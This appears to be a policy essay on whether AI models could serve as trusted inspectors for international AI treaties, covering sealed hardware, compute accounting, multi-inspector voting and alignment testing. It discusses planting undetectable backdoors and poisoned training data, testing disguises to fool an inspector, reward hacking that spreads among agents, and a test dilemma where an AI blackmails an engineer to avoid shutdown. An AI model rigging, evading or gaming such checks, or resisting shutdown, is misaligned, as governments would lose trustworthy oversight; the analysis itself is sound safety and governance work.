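Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with warheads. A country dismantling its weapons has to show that a sealed container holds a real warhead, but detailed radiation measurements could reveal the design. In the late 1990s, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a solution called an information barrier. A detector inside a closed box measures the radiation, and a simple computer compares the result with agreed thresholds, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Inspectors see only a green or red light. The owner may fear that the box secretly stores the measurements, and the inspector may fear that the owner has rigged it to show green. Designers therefore try to keep the electronics simple enough for both sides to examine.

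In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method in which the detectors never display the secret measurement. Suppose neutrons passing through a genuine warhead would add 300 counts to a detector at one spot. The owner secretly presets that detector to 700, and every other detector to whatever number will bring its total to 1,000. If the warhead is genuine, the inspector sees about 1,000 everywhere and learns nothing about the design. A fake that adds 400 counts at the first spot would bring the total there to 1,100.

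The owner could try to cheat by adjusting the detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which to use on the suspect object and which on a warhead known to be genuine. An owner who has tailored one set to a fake has a 50% chance of being caught in each round, or 97% over five rounds. The idea comes from zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography.

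These methods work because a warhead has a few measurable properties that both sides can specify in advance. Nobody can specify a similar measurement for whether a large body of code amounts to forbidden research, so a person or an AI has to read it.

### Agreeing on a model and a question

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an AI could act as a trusted third party. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores its users' data safely, and the business wants to keep its code secret. They agree on a model and a prompt, and allow the model to output only "YES" or "NO". The model must retain nothing from one use to the next, and strict controls must govern what enters and leaves the system. The model must also be good enough at the task for both sides to accept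 its answer.

Harack and colleagues describe where this could happen. Rival governments would jointly build, inspect and guard a data centre, preferably in a neutral country, and use it only for checking compliance. Together, the two proposals suggest the following procedure:

1. The governments agree on a model, an exact question, the records the model may read and the verdicts it may give.
2. They load the model into a computer at the joint facility. Each government checks hashes of the model and its software to make sure that nobody has replaced them.
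3. The inspected country brings its logs, code or messages in encrypted form. The computer compares them with hashes that the country handed over when it did the work.
4. The model reads the records and selects a verdict.
5. A separate program confirms that the output has the agreed form and releases it to both governments.
6. Staff erase the computer's memory while both sides watch.

A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, but 20 answers can identify one item among a million. A rival who could choose the questions freely might therefore extract a secret gradually. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a prototype AI auditor for private code that limits the number of questions for this reason. Governments could also require both sides to approve each question.

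The prototypes built so far rely on trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that other software cannot read. The chip signs a hash of the program it is running, so outsiders can check which program handled their data. Cryptography could hide the data without sealed hardware, but it is far too slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a method that takes about five minutes per token, or fragment of a word, with a fairly small model, so a 100-token answer would take more than eight hours.

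Harack and colleagues also suggest locking a newly trained model with two keys, one held by each government. The country that trained the model could not use it until the model passed inspection, so it would have a strong reason to cooperate. They think governments cannot yet verify compliance with detailed rules on data-centre computing, but could with about five years of serious effort. Protecting the joint facility against a capable state is one of the main unsolved problems.

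### A month of declared workloads

Suppose a declared data centre has 10,000 H100s, and inspectors want to know whether it did any training above the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft. At the speed assumed in the draft, the chips can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. A forbidden run could take as little as 4% of that, or 28 hours with all the chips running, so the inspectors have to account for almost everything the chips did.

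The operator declares 200,000 jobs, mostly inference. An ordinary program adds up the computing these jobs needed and compares it with what the chips could have done. If the jobs account for 97%, the missing 3% is about 8 × 10²³ FLOP a month, which is too little for a forbidden run after one month but enough after two. An inspector that forgets everything after each inspection can't add up the unexplained computing across months unless the operator brings back the earlier records each time or the computer saves a running total that only the next inspection can open.

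The computer then repeats some of the declared work. If it samples the month's computing at random, 74 checks give it a 95% chance of hitting a hidden run that used 4% of the total at least once. Sampling jobs instead would be much less effective, because the forbidden run might be a single job among 200,000.

The AI checks what cannot be checked by arithmetic or by repeating a job. A job labelled "drug discovery" may really train a language model, and repeating it would only confirm that the code ran as recorded. An operator could also split a forbidden run into 60 runs of 2 × 10²² FLOP, each continuing from the previous run's model. The AI would have to recognise that 60 jobs with different names were training the same model.

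The AI inspector would also have to make very few mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one innocent job in 100,000, it would raise at least one false alarm in 86% of months. The agreement therefore needs a third verdict, such as "unclear", that leads to further checks instead of an accusation. Harack and colleagues suggest that human assessors could examine disputed material inside the facility and send out a single yes-or-no judgement. The assessors might then be banned from working for AI companies or, in an extreme case, have to live at an isolated site for years.

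A finding of no violations covers only this data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking declared computing from finding undeclared computing. An AI inspector would help mainly with the first, although an AI could also help intelligence agencies search for hidden sites.

### Reading more records than people can

To check a month of workloads, an AI inspector would have to read a huge number of records and judge confidential material. An AI could also broker terms between governments and invent better verification technology. These four jobs require different abilities and different amounts of trust.

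Inspectors would have the most material to review when checking how people use existing models. Scher proposes screening all prompts, tool use and outputs on monitored chips for forbidden AI research. If a data centre handled a million conversations a day and a person needed one minute to check each, the job would take more than 2,000 full-time inspectors. AI companies already screen conversations for banned uses. Scher expects it to be fairly easy to add AI research to the list, but much harder to prove to foreign inspectors that the screening covers everything.

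That proof depends on complete records, which an AI cannot produce just by being good at reading. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting them through network taps in a gateway device. The taps would record a cluster's traffic but would not determine whether the work was allowed.

Duddu and He's prototype gives some idea of how long an inspection might take. To search a private database, the model reads every record in a fixed order, so the computer's operator cannot tell which ones matter to the person asking. Each record takes about two to three seconds on one H100. The researchers consider this impractical for more than 100,000 records, but an inspector has to read everything anyway, and governments could use more chips. At two seconds each, a million records would take one chip 23 days, or 600 chips less than an hour if they could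 divide the work evenly.

An AI inspector needs to be fast, consistent and hard to fool with disguised records. It can pass difficult cases to a stronger model, so it doesn't have to be brilliant itself. Governments could measure how often it misses violations by secretly planting known ones among the real records.

### Judging confidential material

An AI inspector needs expertise close to that of the researchers who wrote a new algorithm to decide whether it breaks the rules. The inspector also has to keep their secrets when someone tries to extract them. Sealed hardware does not guarantee this, because the model can reveal confidential material in its answer.

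Duddu and He tested this danger with three small open models, using questions designed to make them disclose protected details. Without extra defences, the models did so in 49–100% of cases, depending on the model and task. The researchers then trained the models to resist such attacks and added another AI to check each answer and rewrite any that revealed a secret. Leakage under the same kind of attack fell to 0–4%. The check increased the time per answer from two or three seconds to about 11, or about 40 if the answer needed rewriting.

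Even a 4% leak rate would be unacceptable for a weapon design. But these models could answer in free text, while a treaty inspector could choose only from a few fixed verdicts. Fixed verdicts prevent the model from repeating a secret, though they also give the other government no explanation.

An inspector may also need to test a model directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that good tests can require repeated experiments and retraining with full access to the model's weights. Few governments would give a rival's staff that access, so the report suggests that governments jointly build an "evaluations bot" to run the tests. It also warns against relying on current tests to show how a model tends to behave.

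Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (*Attestable Audits*, 2025) built a simpler version that runs agreed safety tests in a sealed environment without exposing the model or the test questions. It cost 2.2 times as much as running the model on ordinary processors and 21.7 times as much as on GPUs. Newer GPUs have sealed modes, and Duddu and He cite measurements that put the extra cost of sealed hardware below 7%, so price is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

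### Brokering terms

An inventor must explain an idea to an investor to raise money, but the investor may then use it without paying. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting two AI agents bargain inside a sealed computer. If the agents agree, the computer releases the invention and the payment together. Otherwise, it deletes everything. Suppose the invention is worth 100 with investment and 40 to the inventor alone. In the paper's model, the agents split the extra 60 equally, so the inventor gets 70 and the investor 30.

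In the model, the system can also protect a secret only up to a certain value. Suppose thieves need three hardware providers to collude, and each provider's breach has a 50% chance of being detected. Theft is then profitable only if the secret is worth more than 21 times the penalty each provider would face. That may be enough to protect a start-up's invention. But if a government believed that a rival's secrets would decide who controlled superintelligence, it could offer the providers far more than any penalty would cost them.

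Two governments could use a similar broker to find monitoring terms. Each would privately tell its agent how likely detection must be and how much access it could tolerate, and the computer would release either a deal or nothing. This could help rivals who would both accept some deal but are afraid to reveal their limits. It would not help if no such deal existed, as in the hardest cases that Coe and Vaynman describe. The broker also could not make governments honest, because neither agent can test whether a president really puts the risk of catastrophe at 50%, as an investor's agent can test an invention.

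The agents also have to recognise when it is safe to share information. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models play the inventor's agent in 2,000 runs, with simulated security checks. Another model scored how much they disclosed on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the agent learned about its environment | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not sealed | 0.30 |
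| It was sealed, with no proof | 0.45 |
| It was sealed, and a security check passed | 0.47 |
| It was supposedly sealed, but the check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed check than when they had only a claim of security. A passed check led seven to disclose more and three to disclose less. The unsupported claim had a larger average effect than the proof, which suggests that a rival could trick some agents into disclosing information. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, AI players formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate in a sealed setting. A broker built from these models might therefore both leak secrets and miss good deals.

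### Inventing better verification technology

Baker and colleagues list many unsolved technical problems, including how to confirm that a scanned chip matches its published design, detect code written to fool a test that repeats a calculation, and predict how much power a truthfully declared computing job should use. AI could probably help soonest with the software, because people can test a program immediately. Sensors and tamper-proof casings take longer because people have to manufacture them, install them and try to break them. If progress has been slow mainly because few engineers work on verification, as Amodo's account suggests, AI systems that do this research could make a large difference.

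This job requires the most research ability but the least trust. If an AI proposes a better sensor, both governments can build it themselves and try to defeat it. They would still need to look for deliberate weaknesses, since a design can pass every test they think of and still contain one.

An AI that can invent verification technology may also be able to do forbidden AI research. One of Scher's proposals would let chips run only approved models that cannot do such research, but this might exclude the models best at inventing verification technology. Governments could avoid this conflict by developing as much of this technology as possible before an agreement begins, or by confining the stronger models to a jointly guarded facility.

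### Outputs that others can check

Some AI outputs are useful only if people trust the AI, but others can be safe to use even if the AI is unreliable or hostile, because someone else can check them. For example, Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, to check whether networks had been coloured so that no two connected points shared a colour. It was right only 35% of the time, but it succeeded more often at writing a program that did the check correctly. Two governments can read such a program and run it themselves without relying on the model's judgement.

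A machine-checked proof provides stronger assurance. The AI writes a proof in a formal language, and a small, well-understood program checks every step. In 2009, researchers completed such a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, met its specification. The proof took roughly 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code. AI could now do much of that labour for inspection software. For example, it could prove that the program controlling the output can release only the agreed verdicts.

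The proof would still depend on the specification being right and the hardware behaving as described. Governments would have to check both.

| Part of verification | What the AI could supply | How a distrustful government could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling outputs and erasing memory | Software with a proof | Run the proof checker, then examine the specification and hardware |
| Adding up declared computing | A program | Read it and test it on known data |
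| Finding a false record | The location of the suspect record | Repeat the calculation |
| Finding forbidden research | The relevant code and an explanation | Let assessors examine it inside the facility |
| Concluding that there was no forbidden research | A clean verdict | Only indirectly, with other models and planted violations |
| Recommending treaty terms | A proposed text | Read it, though the other side's private limits stay hidden |

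An accusation is easier to check than a finding of compliance, because the AI can point to the violation. If it reports no violation, it may have missed one or ignored it on purpose. Unfortunately, honest governments would need findings of compliance every month, while accusations should be rare.

If zero-knowledge proofs became efficient enough to use on large models, a country could also prove that an agreed program had found no violation in its secret records, without revealing them. This would work only for rules that can be written as a program. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per training run might qualify if the records are complete, but a ban on research that could lead to superintelligence would not.

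Negotiators could depend less on an AI's judgement by choosing rules that let governments check its verdicts themselves. For example, they could limit the total computing a model receives over its lifetime, or permit only training code from an approved list. Such rules would forbid some harmless work and miss some dangerous ideas, so governments would have to decide how much of either they could accept.

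## Whether rival states could trust an AI inspector

Even with carefully chosen rules, some verdicts would depend on the AI's judgement. If the AI reports no violations, a rival may suspect that the inspected country shaped it to overlook them. The inspected country may suspect that its rival shaped the AI to leak secrets or make false accusations. The AI could also be unreliable in ways that neither government intended. The governments could have a second AI examine the first, but any AI they added as a check would raise the same doubts.

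Partial trust in an AI inspector could deter a government from cheating, but only if that government had not rigged the inspector itself. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time is enough to deter cheating. If an honest inspector would catch 95% of breakouts, a tempted government would therefore hold back as long as it saw at least a one-in-three chance that the inspector was honest. A government that had rigged the inspector would know it was not honest, and so would not be deterred.

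Even an AI inspector of doubtful reliability could reassure governments that already fear a race. In the earlier example, a government that put the risk of catastrophe at 50% needed only 33% confidence that its rival was pausing.

### Five ways out of the regress

The two governments could train the inspector together, agreeing on the data and code and watching the run. This would make it harder for either to rig the inspector alone, but nobody can read all the text used to train a large model. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a simple backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour) in models with up to 13 billion parameters. The country with better training methods would also have to share them. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute to train as MIRI's draft allows,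 so the governments would have to train a comparable inspector before the ban began or exempt it.

Publishing the inspector's weights would let both sides search it for backdoors, but they might miss one. In 2022, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of its answers will detect. For some simple kinds of model, the backdoor can be hidden even from someone who has the weights.

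Open weights also let a government privately test ways to disguise violations. If each disguise has a 1% chance of fooling the inspector, a government that tries 300 on its own copy has a 95% chance of finding one that works. The governments could make this harder by choosing the inspector at random from several models after the inspected country has handed over hashes of its records.

Rival states could also use several inspectors from different makers at once. The table assumes three inspectors that each miss 10% of violations and wrongly accuse an honest country in 1% of inspections, with independent errors.

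| Rule for an accusation | Violations missed | False accusations | Violations missed if one inspector never accuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inspector is enough | 0.1% | 3% | 1% |
| Two must agree | 2.8% | 0.03% | 19% |
| All three must agree | 27% | 0.0001% | 100% |

Requiring two of the three inspectors to agree is the best compromise. A country could not clear itself by rigging one inspector, and a rival that rigged one to accuse every time would produce false accusations in only 2% of inspections. However, the inspectors' errors are unlikely to be independent. Companies train their models on much of the same text, and some models learn from other companies' models, so one disguise might fool all three. Baker and colleagues note that researchers are still largely unclear on how to combine verification methods so that they cover each other's weaknesses without creating new ones.

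Inspectors that read each other's work could also influence each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems containing a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, but 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. These agents were writing code, not inspecting it, but the results suggest that an inspector could behave very differently in a group than when tested alone.

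Governments could reduce this danger by wiping the inspectors' memories between inspections and not showing them each other's verdicts. When Vaid gave agents a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

A fourth option is a model released years before the treaty, when neither government would have had this inspection in mind. Both could compare its hash with copies that people had held for years. evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current models pretty well aligned and worries mainly about future ones, which is another reason to prefer an old model. But an old model may not recognise new research methods, and a cheating government could use a more capable AI to disguise its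 work from the inspector. Updating the model would again raise the question of who had shaped it.

Finally, people could recheck some of the inspector's work. This would reveal common errors but probably not a rare, deliberate one. If one job in 200,000 is forbidden, people who reread 3,000 randomly chosen jobs have a 1.5% chance of seeing it. Testing the inspector with planted violations would not expose a backdoor that responds only to a secret signal. Rechecking would also let people see the confidential records that the AI was supposed to keep from them.

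Governments could avoid depending on any of these solutions by using the AI as an extra check. In Gan's example, if chip counts, sensors and whistleblowers already gave a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time, they would still deter cheating even if the AI were rigged. An honest AI that caught 80% of the breakouts those methods missed would cut a cheater's chance of success from 68% to 14%.

### What tests of alignment can establish

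Evaluators cannot yet rule out serious misalignment even when the developer cooperates. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Limited capabilities would do little to reassure governments choosing an AI inspector, because inspection requires a capable model.

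Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. Anthropic gave evaluators much more access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid speeding up other developers. A rival government would want to see the redacted evidence and would be unlikely to accept a veto over what it could report.

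Anthropic also argues that there is little risk that anyone has deliberately engineered misalignment into its models. That may be a reasonable judgement about its staff, but a rival state would worry that a government had ordered them to do it. Nor would a rival be reassured by the report's review of the risk assessment, which was written by Anthropic's own model, Claude. The report also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

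An AI inspector could learn to do well in practice inspections without becoming trustworthy. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this problem in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using fictional dilemmas in which an AI could misbehave, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples gave ethical reasons for the good behaviour, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set. But training on cases this similar to the test did not reduce misalignment on separate audits.

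Training on conversations in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas produced the same improvement on the test with one twenty-eighth as much text, and also improved results on a broader audit. This suggests that good behaviour can carry over to situations unlike those in training, perhaps including an inspection. But if governments trained an inspector directly on practice inspections, they would no longer have an independent test of whether it had learned more than how to pass them.

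Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies the internal workings of AI models, is less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Lindsey wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also fears that developers will catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The team is developing ways to monitor a model's internal activity. Two governments that shared an inspector could both use such methods, since both would have the inspector's weights.

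Researchers do not agree on what to measure. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AIs might try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on alignment tests.

Good behaviour in nearly every case may not be enough either. *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS, 2026) suggests that AI could pose a greater than 10% existential risk even if it does roughly what people intend on the vast majority of inputs. Owen Cotton-Barratt replies that most of the risk comes from AIs with consistently bad goals. Whoever is right about AI in general, rare failures matter a great deal for an inspector. Almost all the records it reads will show no violation, so it could handle 99.99% of them correctly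 and still miss the only one that does.

### How often an inspector would raise a false alarm

An AI inspector also has to answer "unclear" when it can't tell whether a country is complying. If it guessed about an unfamiliar training method, it could accuse a compliant country of a breakout.

Even a small error rate would create a large risk of a false accusation over many inspections. Inspecting two countries monthly during a 36-month pause would take 72 inspections. If each had a 1% chance of producing a false accusation, there would be a 52% chance of at least one. Keeping that chance below 5% would require an error rate of less than one in 1,400. To be 95% confident of such a rate, testers would need about 4,200 realistic trial inspections without a false accusation.

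### Whether AI could make an agreement sustain itself

If both governments trusted an AI inspector, it might make monitoring cheap enough that they would prefer to keep the agreement. In Gan's example, the unit cost of monitoring would have to fall 78%, from 27 to about 6, before the countries would pay for enough monitoring to hold a breakout's chance of success to 5% at the start of a pause.

This calculation uses Gan's formulas but does not appear in the paper. The next table extends it to later points in the pause and to a follower that has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind. The highest affordable unit cost is each country's gain from cooperating, 1.5, divided by the number of findings needed.

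| When the breakout begins | Response window in months | Findings needed a month | Highest affordable unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 12.0 | 0.25 | 6.0 |
| Month 12 | 8.61 | 0.35 | 4.3 |
| Month 24 | 5.74 | 0.52 | 2.9 |
| Start, with equal compute | 4.4 | 0.68 | 2.2 |
| Month 24, with equal compute | 1.22 | 2.46 | 0.6 |

Monitoring at these costs would use up the whole gain from cooperating, so it would have to cost even less for either country to benefit from the agreement.

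If AI cut the cost of monitoring this far, governments would need much less trust in each other. With a 95% chance of catching a breakout in time, a country would do better to comply even if it were only about 1.4% confident that its rival would. At the original cost, it would need 36% confidence, even with the most monitoring the countries would buy. This is the best argument that AI could make an agreement self-sustaining, though each government would have to trust the inspector instead of its rival.

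AI would probably reduce some monitoring costs much more than others. It could read logs and code far more cheaply than people, but governments would still have to pay for sensors, secure buildings and visits to suspicious sites. If reading accounted for half the cost and AI made it free, the unit cost would fall to 13.5. Gan finds that an agreement could then last until month 31.8, but that even if the countries spent their entire gain on monitoring, a breakout on the first day would still have a 26% chance of success.

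The same progress in AI could also help a state that cheats. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as a year earlier. If a secret programme did everything twice as fast, the 12-month response window would shrink to six months, and the highest affordable unit cost would fall from 6 to 3. Better AI therefore helps sustain an agreement only if it cuts the cost of monitoring faster than it shortens the window.

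A pause could also leave the inspector at a disadvantage. Its abilities would stay at the level the agreement allowed, while a secret programme's AI kept improving and could help disguise the programme's records. The inspector would be least likely to detect this late in a successful breakout, when detection mattered most. Governments could let the inspector improve during the pause, but that would require exempting research that might also improve AI in general.

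### Whether a trustworthy inspector would arrive in time

An AI that can tell whether a new algorithm is a step towards superintelligence probably understands enough to help invent such an algorithm. AI might therefore be unable to make the hardest inspection judgements until it is also capable enough to be dangerous.

Dangerous AI may arrive before an AI inspector that rival states could trust. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list which says that Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic. Dario Amodei replied that this item was ordinary business. AI is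 starting to do the research that an agreement would restrict, while evaluators still cannot confidently rule out that it is misaligned.

One reply is that governments need not wait for such an advanced inspector, because existing AI could already do part of the work. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read the code that agents submitted and approved only one of 172 cheats. This is impressive, but real violations would be more varied, and violators would try harder to hide them. Rejecting nearly every cheat also did not stop cheating from spreading, as 59 of 172 agents who saw the cheats still copied them.

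Existing models could also reduce the number of human inspectors needed. Checking a million conversations a day would take more than 2,000 inspectors, but about 21 could do it if an AI passed them only the most suspicious 1%. Other inspectors could reread a sample of the conversations the AI had cleared, though this would have the same limits as any spot check.

AI can also help with alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception. The best methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they were developed on, and outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Tests for whether a method worked already existed for these problems. Verification technology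 also has problems where progress can be measured, such as building a sensor that detects disguised training, so existing AI might make rapid progress there.

These results do not show that AI can solve alignment in general. Anthropic cautions that such tests are only proxies for real misalignment, and that nobody checked whether the improvements would last through extensive further training. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI inspector is secretly loyal to one government.

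The timing problem is most serious for a plan that waits for a trustworthy AI before pausing. Governments could instead begin with a shutdown that people can verify, using existing AI to read records and improve the sensors. They could give AI harder judgements as the evidence about its alignment improves, and the pause would give researchers time to gather that evidence. An AI inspector is therefore more promising for prolonging an agreement than for starting one. Governments would still have to be frightened enough to accept the early disruption.

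### Findings that nobody acts on, and states that refuse

Even if an AI inspector's verdict were reliable, governments would still have to decide how to respond. North Korea's case showed that inspectors can give years of warning without making other governments more willing to act. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes substantial political will from the start.

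Governments can also disagree in good faith about what the evidence means. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Rival governments would each be tempted to choose the interpretation that suited them. An AI could explain which interpretation was most likely, but a leader who did not want a confrontation could still call the finding inconclusive.

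An AI inspector also cannot read records that a state refuses to hand over. But it might make refusal more revealing by giving honest governments less reason to refuse. If, for example, 20% of governments are cheating and always refuse inspection, and half of the honest ones refuse in order to protect their secrets, a government that refuses has a 33% chance of being a cheat. If an AI that reliably kept secrets reduced refusals among honest governments to 5%, that chance would rise to 83%, and other states would have much better grounds for sanctions.

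An AI inspector works only if honest governments trust it. If they have good reason to fear that a rival has rigged it, many will refuse inspection, and a government that is cheating can refuse with the same excuse.
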